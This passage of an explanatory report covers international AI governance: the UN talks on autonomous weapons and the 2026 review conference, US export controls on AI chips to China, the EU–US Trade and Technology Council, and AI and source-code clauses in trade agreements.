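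Under principle (c), the late addition, human–machine interaction should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with international law. This interaction "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life, and its extent depends on factors such as "the operational context". Supporters of a treaty got a link between lawful use and human involvement, while the United States avoided any mention of control and could count engineers' work years before a battle as involvement. In the case of the tank-hunting drone, Austria could argue that the officer must know what is in the search area on the day, and the United States could answer that thorough testing and a properly considered launch order are enough. *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, points out that "operational context" might mean one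 particular attack or simply that the system "will be used at sea".

Principle (h), mainly an American idea, says that "consideration should be given" to using the new technologies to uphold compliance with humanitarian law. The United States saw it as recording the possibility that autonomy could save civilians, for example if a drone hits a tank where an older weapon would have hit the house next to it. Treaty supporters could accept the principle because agreeing to consider a benefit did not commit them to the view that it exists. Article 36 still disliked the wording. The group argued that soldiers can always comply with the law by not attacking, and that the word "upholding" assumes armies already comply.

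### What each side wanted

| | What they asked for | Their main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Chile and other treaty supporters | A binding treaty with bans, limits or both | Decisions to kill need a human; nobody may be answerable for a machine's errors; arms races |
| France and Germany, in 2019 | A political declaration, perhaps leading to a code of conduct | The group's findings were ready to put into practice |
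| United States | No new law; voluntary norms and good practice | Existing law is enough; autonomy can make attacks more accurate |
| Russia | No new law; discussion of future weapons only | Existing law is enough; many weapons in service already have some autonomy |
| China, in 2018 | A short protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons | Such weapons would make it easier to go to war |
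| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Bans on unpredictable weapons and on those aimed at people; limits on all others | Users must be able to foresee and limit the effects |

By November 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counted 30 states in favour of a ban on autonomous weapons. It included China, but noted that China supported a ban only on their use. China's working paper of April 2018 listed five features of the weapons it had in mind: they would be lethal, act without any human intervention for the whole mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that targets only tanks, and that an officer might be able to call back, would not qualify. Weapons that kill indiscriminately are also already illegal. China could therefore support such a ban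 and give up almost nothing that its forces were likely to want.

Earlier treaties offer precedents both for banning only the use of a weapon and for banning its development as well. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers bans their use and transfer but not their production. It would also be hard to ban research on software that steers both civilian and military drones. On the other hand, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical weapons, and several powers then built up enormous stocks of them. States did not agree a treaty against making and keeping them until 1993.

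The ICRC, which has a recognised role in promoting the laws of war, wanted broader rules than China did but not a ban on all autonomous weapons. Its *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024) calls for prohibiting unpredictable systems and those "designed or used to apply force against persons", with binding restrictions on the rest. Under these rules, the drone could remain legal as a weapon against tanks, perhaps with a smaller search area and a shorter flight, but would be illegal if its software looked for people carrying rifles.

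Acheson argues that a treaty faces opposition because a handful of governments are already building these weapons. Bruun notes that Australia, France, Israel, Japan and the United States, which all stressed the military and humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons in 2020, were developing them. Their interest is a reason to check their arguments, but it does not refute them. Some of the arguments can support either side. Pakistan warned that states would go to war more readily if they had no soldiers to lose. Other delegates replied that a state that has lost only a machine is under less pressure to retaliate.

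### Whether existing humanitarian law is enough

Nobody in the talks denied that international humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Three of its rules are especially relevant. An attacker must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take precautions to spare civilians. All three require judgements about a specific situation. If a school bus drives into a drone's search area an hour after launch, the strike may no longer be lawful, and the officer who launched it may not know the bus is there.

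The United States, Russia, Israel and Australia thought these rules were sufficient. In their view, if the officer cannot predict what the drone will do, launching it may already be illegal, so a new treaty would add nothing. They also cited weapons reviews. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Many states that wanted new rules supported these reviews too.

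Austria replied that each state carries out the reviews at its own discretion, so they do not produce a common standard. The reviews are also mostly secret, and a group of scientists told the experts that functions based on machine learning are hard to examine. Brazil feared that autonomy would weaken the idea that people answer for their choices. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, argued that autonomous weapons would breach the Martens Clause, a long-standing rule that conduct in war must meet "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers it. Such a breach is hard to establish when governments disagree widely about what the public conscience demands.

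The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records both positions without choosing between them. The CCW's history supports the treaty supporters on one point, which is that a specific rule may still be useful when existing law already applies to a weapon. General humanitarian law already applied to blinding lasers in 1995, but states banned them anyway because they wanted a clear rule that did not depend on each army's judgement. But such a rule needs states' support, and few armies were relying on blinding lasers when states agreed to ban them.

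### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" became the best-known phrase in the debate. The NGO Article 36 promoted it from 2013 to avoid arguments over how to define autonomy. The experts agreed that autonomy is a spectrum with no clear line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, so a definition based on technology could become outdated or leave easy loopholes. A rule requiring human control would apply regardless of a weapon's technical capabilities.

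The phrase is appealing partly because it is vague. The chair's summary shows that delegations disagreed about whether someone must supervise a weapon in real time, be able to stop it after launch, or only set limits beforehand on its targets, area and time. Some delegations pointed out that many weapons already in use allow no real-time supervision. There is always a point after which nobody can intervene, as with a shell in flight. Requiring someone to supervise the drone until impact could therefore also rule out weapons that most states regard as ordinary.

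American delegates preferred "human judgement", a term from a Pentagon directive that requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They objected that "control" can mean contradictory things. An operator who steers a missile by hand has plenty of control but may still hit the wrong building, while an officer who relies on accurate software has less control but may carry out their intention better. Critics could reply that "appropriate" is no clearer than "meaningful" and lets each army decide what is appropriate.

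France opposed the phrase "human control" in the 2019 report, even though its defence minister had said earlier that year that France would never give a life-or-death decision to a machine that would "escape any form of human control".

States' positions moved somewhat closer in 2020. Bruun reports agreement that human control is a means to comply with the law and depends on context. The United States itself suggested limits on tasks, targets, time and area, as did Austria, Brazil and the ICRC. States agreed more on what an officer should be able to do than on what to call it, but remained far apart on whether any of it should be a legal duty.

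### Declarations outside the UN talks

While the talks stalled, the United States and its allies wrote their own principles for military AI. These cover much more than weapons, including software for intelligence, logistics and planning, and none is legally binding between states.

| Text | Who adopted or endorsed it | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| US defence principles, February 2020 | The US Department of Defense | AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable |
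| NATO's principles, October 2021 | 30 allies | Six similar principles, with lawfulness first |
| Call to action from the first summit on responsible military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | To use military AI responsibly and in line with international law, and to keep people accountable |
| US Political Declaration, February 2023, revised that November | More than 40 states by the end of November 2023 and nearly 60 a year later, without China or Russia | Ten measures, including legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, testing and training |

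The Political Declaration is the most precise of the four. An endorser that buys the tank-hunting drone should review its legality, define its purpose, test it against that purpose, and train its operators not to trust it blindly. The endorser should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which comes from the Pentagon's principle of governability. The declaration does not require a person to approve the strike or forbid software that targets people. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, it is moderately precise but imposes no legal obligation and involves no delegation, since no outside body checks whether endorsers follow it.

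The text also lost a commitment to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The version that the United States presented in The Hague included it, but the November version, which most endorsers joined, does not mention nuclear weapons.

These texts could complement a treaty. Most military AI is not a weapon, so the CCW could never have dealt with all of it, and a treaty would depend on armies knowing how to test their software. Austria and Belgium, which both want a treaty, also endorsed the Political Declaration. The texts could also displace a treaty, because a government asked for binding commitments can point to its voluntary ones. The United States still preferred voluntary norms at the CCW in 2026, but it had opposed a treaty for years before it wrote the declaration, so the declaration can hardly be the cause. The declaration also did not visibly reduce support for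 a treaty, which kept growing after 2023. It probably changed few minds, but it gave treaty opponents a better answer to their critics.

Support for the summit declarations has since shrunk. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, did not sign, even though it was not legally binding.

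### The Review Conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026, and the parties had given the expert group until then to do the preparatory work. In September 2026 the experts agreed on a report that defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control, a concept that states had been unable to include in a report seven years earlier. Campaigners complained that the new report did not deal properly with weapons designed to strike people, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*.

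The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting or open to a binding instrument. Russia held up the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported.

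*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account relies on what delegates said in the corridors. During the last night, supporters of a treaty offered one concession after another. They replaced the "protocol" with an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements. Around 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

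The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. The parties will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. In Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the ministry argues that progress is still possible despite geopolitical tensions, and that the consensus rule made an immediate mandate for a binding treaty unattainable. It could add that all the main military powers had accepted that there should be some kind of instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but also described the glass as half full or half empty.

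The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold objects mainly that Russia and the United States can each veto a binding text again in 2028.

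The group's successive mandates give each side some support.

| Decided in | The group's task |
|---|---|
| 2016 | To "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" |
| 2019 | To clarify, consider and develop "aspects of the normative and operational framework" |
| 2021 | To consider proposals and elaborate possible measures |
| 2023 | To formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", whatever its legal nature |
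| 2026 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The Swiss ministry is right that the new mandate goes further than any before it, because the task is now to produce a complete text rather than options. But that change took ten years, and the parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty in any of these mandates. A full draft may also make little difference to a state that objects to binding rules in principle.

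Løvold concludes that serious states should now work outside the CCW. They could use the General Assembly or a separate conference like the one that produced the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. A treaty made this way would bind only the states that joined it, and the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. In 2019 Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin could not identify a state willing to lead and pay for a separate process. The seven countries behind the November proposal are now the most likely candidates, though they made that proposal within the CCW.

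## US–China rivalry and export controls, 2017–2022

While the weapons talks went on in Geneva, the United States used its own laws to restrict China's access to AI technology. It tightened its screening of foreign investment in 2018, blacklisted Chinese surveillance companies in 2019, and cut off sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. These measures bound companies in many countries.

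### How AI became a security issue

Political scientists use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to national security to justify exceptional measures. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe it in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), someone with authority claims that something, such as the nation, faces a threat to its survival, and asks for measures beyond ordinary politics. The attempt succeeds if its audience, such as a legislature, accepts the claim, whether or not it is true.

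China's 2017 plan aimed at world leadership in AI by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board, predicted that China would dominate the AI industries by the same year. In 2022 the US government cited China's goal among its reasons for the chip controls. Most national AI strategies aimed at leadership, but few of those countries had China's resources or its military ambitions.

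The US National Security Strategy of December 2017 called China and Russia "revisionist powers" that wanted to reshape the world against American interests. It listed AI among the technologies the country should prioritise and warned of the danger of rivals combining AI with personal and commercial data. It also promised to work with Congress on stricter screening of foreign investment.

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission argued that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China. It wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, and to work with Japan and the Netherlands to keep China from getting advanced chipmaking machines. Much of this became policy within two years.

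To study how common such language was, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific groups, CNN and *The New York Times*, and marked passages with 30 codes. "Risk" came up 1,135 times, "threat" 383 times and "adversary" 255 times. The government texts used two kinds of security language. One names an enemy and calls for urgent action, while the other describes possible harms without naming a culprit and calls for precautions.

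The clearest contrast is between the commission's report and President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Militarization made up 10.67% of all codings in the report and 1.60% in the order, while regulation made up 3.34% and 20.32%. The researchers also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report. They cite the 2019 interim report, but a count that high may come from the much longer final report.

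One analysis of 25 hand-picked texts suggests that documents from Donald Trump's first term mostly spoke of threats and those from Biden's term of risks, though it calls the evidence inconclusive. The two administrations' actions don't fit that pattern well, since Biden's government imposed the chip controls and tightened them the same month it issued the executive order. The texts can show that both kinds of language existed, but they are a poor guide to what a government will do.

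### Investment, blacklists and subsidies

Congress passed two relevant laws in August 2018 as part of the annual defence act. One widened the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews deals for security risks. The committee had mainly examined deals that gave a foreign buyer control of an American company, but the law let it also review some minority investments, for example if a Chinese fund bought 10% of an AI chip start-up and got a seat on the board. The law covers investors from every country, but its sponsors were mostly worried about China.

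The other law, the Export Control Reform Act, gave the Commerce Department permanent authority over exports of civilian goods with military uses, and required it to identify "emerging" technologies that needed controls. The department included AI in a list of candidates that November. However, its first AI-specific control, in January 2020, covered only a narrow type of software for analysing satellite and aerial images. Exports of AI software are harder to control than exports of advanced chips, because researchers publish their methods and anyone can copy code, while chips are physical goods that very few factories can make.

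In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send listed organisations American goods, software or technology, and are usually refused. Twenty of the 28 were police bodies in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii. The department said all 28 were implicated in the repression and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Someone from Megvii was also on the committee behind China's AI governance principles, which carried no penalties. The US listing penalised selected organisations, but the United States had no general rule against surveillance technology that applied to all users.

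The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 offered chipmakers $39 billion in subsidies for American factories. A company that takes the money must agree not to significantly expand advanced chip production in China for ten years.

### The chip rule in numbers

The Commerce Department announced its chip controls on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricts sales to China of advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the machines that make them. It also covers some chips made abroad with American technology, and limits the help Americans can give to advanced Chinese chip factories. Sellers can apply for a licence, but for AI chips officials start from a "presumption of denial".

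Earlier controls often depended on whether the exporter knew that a buyer would use the goods for weapons. The Bureau argued that this no longer worked because China was deliberately breaking down the barriers between its civilian and military industries. The new rule was therefore based on the chip itself, largely regardless of the buyer, so a Chinese hospital that wanted chips to analyse scans would face the same presumption as a missile laboratory.

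The rule covered chips that met two conditions. First, the Bureau multiplied the trillions of operations a chip could perform per second by the bit length (the number of binary digits in each number it processed), and the result had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performed 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second met this threshold, as did one that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions.

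The rule covered the A100, a chip from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Nvidia advertised it at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,992, and its link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, whose link ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Its other main specifications were the same or nearly the same, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, The Express Tribune reported.

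| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second at 16 bits | 312 trillion | About the same |
| Score (operations × bit length) | 4,992 | About the same |
| Link speed | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| October 2022 rule | Covered | Not covered |
| October 2023 revision | Covered | Covered |

The link matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A slower link lengthens only the exchange, not the arithmetic. Suppose a round of training takes one second of arithmetic, after which each chip exchanges 120 gigabytes. The exchange takes 0.2 seconds on an A100 and 0.3 seconds on an A800, so the round takes only about 8% longer. The actual slowdown depends on the model and on how well engineers overlap the two steps.

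The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged the problem a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It had learned that chips outside the rule could be nearly as useful for training AI. The revision dropped the link-speed condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip, and the rule now covered the A800.

The revision also added a test of performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. For example, three chips that each score 1,700 have a combined score of 5,100, although each is far below the 4,800 threshold. A data-centre chip that scores at least 1,600 now needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. If each of the three chips measures 280 square millimetres, its density is about 6.1 and it needs a licence.

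### One government's rules

These controls had the legal force that the principles documents lacked. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The controls were also far more precise than a call for "robust" or "trustworthy" AI. Nvidia could design a chip to fall just below the threshold because it knew exactly what the threshold was. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the controls rank low only on delegation, because the agency that wrote the rules also interprets and enforces them.

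The 2022 text describes the chip control as "unilateral". The United States imposed it without waiting for Japan and the Netherlands, which added their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023. China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States answered that trade tribunals cannot review its national security decisions.

The Bureau also held no public consultation before the rule took effect, though it did speak to its industry advisers. It later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. The Bureau had issued most of its earlier rules the same way, so skipping the consultation was not clearly an exceptional measure of the kind that securitization is supposed to justify. The rule's scope was more unusual, because it restricted a whole country's access to a commercial technology.

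The export controls were strict but had gaps. By 2023 the Bureau knew of reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

The controls remain in force in late 2026, but they are looser for some chips and tighter for some routes. Since January 2026, officials have judged applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The limit for this review is a score of 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the number its maker has sold in the United States. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that 879,000 were approved from December 2025 to May 2026. That total does not show how many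 chips were delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200's product line to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Sales of the most advanced chips to China are still banned. On 16 November 2026, the US government issued a rule barring Chinese companies from remotely using restricted chips in other countries (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The rule also requires new licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

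### Did rivalry block cooperation?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a government preoccupied with beating a rival will spend more on the race, take less care and find agreements harder to reach. In its final report, for example, the security commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russia and China to break it. The United States also joined the Global Partnership on AI partly to counter China. The chip controls probably added to the distrust. Any treaty limiting the computing power used for AI would need inspections of data centres, and China now has a reason to hide how many foreign chips it owns and how it got them.

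The two governments still agreed on international texts on AI at tense moments. Both accepted the G20 AI principles in June 2019, a month after Washington put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. Both endorsed the call to action on military AI in The Hague in February 2023, four months after the October 2022 chip rule. President Xi Jinping launched his Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for international cooperation, the day after the United States announced tighter controls in October 2023.

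Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at Cambridge, also found more common ground than expected in a larger set of texts, 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies. The usual account of US–China rivalry predicted fragmentation, but the study found shared priorities behind different approaches. International bodies tend to leave out whatever their members cannot agree on, so their documents probably make agreement look wider than it is.

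China and the United States accepted some of the same texts, but none of these was binding. Their rivalry therefore did not prevent general agreement, though it may partly explain why neither country accepted limits on its own AI. It is not the full explanation, because the OECD's members, most of them American allies, also chose a non-binding text without China's involvement, and Russia did more than China to obstruct the weapons talks.

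National security concerns can also lead states to cooperate. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the United States gave up its biological weapons programme for its own security, before states negotiated a treaty against such weapons. A government that fears AI-assisted bioweapons might likewise impose safeguards at home that protect everyone. This depends on whether it considers the technology or its rival the greater danger.

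### The arms-race comparison

Officials and journalists often called the competition an "AI arms race". Carnegie Endowment (2019) warned that such framings encouraged "a culture of insecurity premised on antiquated Cold War rhetoric". Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, conclude that competition over AI is real but not a classic arms race. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, think the metaphor distorts how AI develops and prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race".

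The US–China rivalry in AI differs from a classic arms race, in which two states build up weapons because each fears the other's. Companies do most of the work on AI, mainly for paying customers. Nvidia, for example, designed the A800 chip so that it could keep selling to China under US export controls. A missile manufacturer does not redesign its product to keep selling to the enemy, and a government in an arms race would not normally approve the sale of 879,000 units to the other side.

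The comparison fits military AI better, since both countries' armed forces want the technology and each watches what the other is doing. It also had practical effects whether or not it was accurate. If AI is a race, any delay for testing or negotiation gives the other side an advantage. The Asilomar AI Principles had warned in 2017 that competing teams might cut corners on safety for this reason.

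## The EU–US Trade and Technology Council and AI clauses in trade agreements

The Biden administration, which cut China off from advanced chips, also tried to bring US AI policy closer to Europe's. President Joe Biden and the EU's leaders launched the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021 but gave it no power to make rules. Other governments put articles on AI into binding trade agreements but worded the articles so loosely that a state could hardly break them. The enforceable commitments were in clauses on data and software, most of which did not mention AI.

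### The Council and its statement on AI

The Council first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021 and divided its work among ten groups. The group on technology standards was mainly responsible for AI, while others dealt with export controls, data governance and the misuse of technology. The White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021) describes the cooperation as "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of the two sides, so neither had to change its laws to match the other's.

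In an attached statement on AI, both sides promised to keep following the OECD Recommendation, to discuss how to measure accuracy and bias, and to study AI's effects on jobs. They opposed "rights-violating systems of social scoring". Two months later, UNESCO's members agreed to broader wording that omitted "rights-violating". An earlier draft of the statement, in the Council of the EU working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), also contained an agreement to develop a common toolkit for evaluating face recognition and other biometric identification, but the final version omits it.

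### The roadmap, the list of terms and the voluntary code

At its third meeting, in December 2022, the Trade and Technology Council presented the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), a plan for evaluating AI and managing its risks. The roadmap planned three expert groups. One would agree on the meaning of terms such as "risk" and "bias", another would work on technical standards and a public collection of measurement methods, and the third would track AI incidents and new risks. If this worked, a company selling loan software in both markets might be able to test it for bias once, with a method both sides recognised.

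The same document says the two sides might disagree about who should assess risks, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how to balance regulation with voluntary measures. The EU's draft AI Act would have made risk management a legal duty for the maker of the loan software. The American counterpart was a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Congress had passed no general AI law that negotiators could align with Europe's. The European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023) reports that the Commission and NIST also ruled out having the Council write joint standards. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, considered the December meeting pivotal but thought the Council's impact was limited because it was non-binding.

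The first list of shared terms, with 65 entries, came out at the fourth meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023. Before its release, the consumer advocacy paper *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) warned that officials might define "bias" too narrowly to cover every kind of discrimination addressed in the EU, and that their definition could pre-empt the AI Act. The list had no legal force, however, and EU lawmakers followed the OECD for the most important definition, that of an AI system.

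In Luleå the two sides also announced a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, meant to cover the years before any law took effect. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president who co-chaired the Council, promised a draft within weeks. The work then moved to the G7, which published a code that October, and the Council never issued its own.

The Council's sixth meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, was the last of Biden's presidency. No treaty obliged his successor to continue the Council. Donald Trump's second administration used tariffs to press for changes in European technology rules. It would not lower tariffs on steel and aluminium unless the EU eased some of the rules, according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules*.

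### AI articles that ask for an effort

Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) finds that 2.5% of trade agreements worldwide mention AI. It counts 14 such agreements in the Asia-Pacific region, nine of which have provisions specifically on AI.

One of the earliest trade agreements with an AI clause was the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in June 2020. Under the AI article in the *Text of the DEPA*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, the parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks". They must also try to consider internationally recognised principles, such as transparency and fairness. Singapore had already published a voluntary framework for companies, so it could meet both requirements without doing more.

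The agreement lets one party take another to arbitration, and in theory this covers the AI article, but the complaining state would have to show that the other had not tried to follow it. The articles on moving data across borders and on where companies keep their servers are much firmer, but an annex exempts them from arbitration. The three countries had signed similar data commitments in the CPTPP, an 11-country Pacific trade agreement with its own tribunals. China applied to join the partnership in 2021, and South Korea joined in 2024.

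Singapore's digital agreements with Australia, in force since December 2020, and with Britain, in force since June 2022, also treat AI as a subject for cooperation. The agreement with Australia provides for sharing research and industry practices. Under the general cooperation article in the UK government's *UK-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023), the parties "shall endeavour to cooperate on areas of mutual interest". Both agreements also restrict governments' access to companies' source code, in clauses that are not qualified by the word "endeavour".

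### Access to data across borders

Developers train AI on data, so rules about moving data affect what they can build. The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has been in force since July 2020. Under its digital chapter, published as the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), no party may "prohibit or restrict" transfers of data, including personal information, that a covered company makes for its business. An American online shop can therefore normally send its Mexican customers' purchase records to Texas and train a recommendation system on them. Mexico could stop the transfer only if this was necessary for a legitimate public purpose and not disguised protectionism. A separate article forbids governments from requiring companies to use local servers as a condition of doing business. If a state breaks these rules, another party can take it to a panel and may eventually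 withdraw trade benefits.

The EU takes the opposite default and lets personal data leave only if they stay protected. The simplest way to ensure this is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that another country's protection is essentially equivalent to Europe's. Companies can then send data there without special safeguards. If the shop had French customers, it would need an adequacy decision covering the United States or another safeguard, such as contract terms approved by the Commission. Japan received a decision in January 2019. The EU's top court struck down the decision covering the United States in July 2020, largely because of surveillance by US intelligence agencies, and companies had to rely on other safeguards until a new decision in July 2023. An adequacy decision covers only the transfer, so the shop would still need a legal basis for using the data to train AI.

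Japan tried to bridge these approaches with the phrase "data free flow with trust", which Prime Minister Shinzo Abe introduced in Davos in January 2019. G20 leaders adopted it in Osaka that June, although India, Indonesia and South Africa did not join a related declaration on digital trade. The phrase did not specify what would create trust. In Europe, trust requires data protection law with independent authorities, whereas under a USMCA footnote, laws that only enforce companies' voluntary privacy promises are sufficient. Governments could all support the phrase without changing their rules, and adequacy decisions and trade clauses continued to determine which transfers were legal.

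### A regulator inspects a lending algorithm

The USMCA also bars governments from requiring access to software's source code (the instructions that programmers write), or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The clause protects only software owned by someone from another member country. It was meant to prevent forced technology transfer, in which a government makes foreign companies reveal their technology before they can do business. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact-finding investigation* notes that American officials had accused China of this.

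Suppose a Canadian agency suspects that an American company's loan-scoring software treats women unfairly. Its position depends on how it investigates.

| What the agency does | Position under the USMCA |
|---|---|
| Demands the code while investigating complaints against one lender | Allowed, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure |
| Requires a private auditor to read the code of all scoring software before any lender may use it | Conflicts with the ban, so Canada would need another exception |
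| Tests the software with invented applicants, without seeing the code | Probably allowed, though access to the technical interface is disputed |
| Buys the software for its own use and asks for the code in the contract | Outside the chapter, which excludes government procurement |

The first demand is legal because the ban has an exception for a regulator or court that needs the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The company can still treat the code as a trade secret after disclosing it. Canada might argue that each audit before launch is also a "specific" inspection, but the exception covers disclosure to a regulatory body and does not mention private auditors.

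Canada could then invoke the treaty's general exceptions, but it would have to justify the audit rule as necessary. Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, thinks relying on these exceptions would be risky while there are no agreed international standards for governing algorithms. Financial regulators may have another defence, because the treaty lets them take measures to keep banks sound. That defence would suit an audit of whether the software approves too many bad loans better than an audit for discrimination.

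It is also unclear how much of a machine-learning system the ban covers. The bias could lie in the training data or the model's parameters, even if the programmers' code contains no rule about women. If the data and parameters do not count as source code, the agency may be able to demand what it most needs without using an exception.

Other treaties have different limits. According to Irion, the CPTPP protects only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, while the EU–UK agreement has exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators concerned with public safety online. The EU–UK clause, which Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* reproduces, also confirms that general exceptions can apply to certification procedures, which would help a government defend compulsory checks before sale. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement has no source-code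 clause.

### Do the clauses obstruct AI audits?

Critics object mainly to giving up powers before anyone knows which ones regulators will need. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, note that auditors have not settled how to examine large AI models or how much access they need to do so. Auditors who can only question a model and read its answers do less thorough work, and a weak audit may give the public false confidence. They also criticise the exceptions for covering mostly regulators and courts, when private auditors, researchers and workers' representatives may need information too. They would prefer to delete the clauses and protect companies through trade-secret law.

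Irion extends the objection to testing done without access to the source code. Testers often reach a system through a technical interface, which is also written in source code. On this reading, a law requiring companies to open their interfaces to researchers could breach the ban. This reading seems strained when a tester only sends inputs and receives outputs, since that reveals none of the code, but treaties that leave "source code" undefined do not rule it out.

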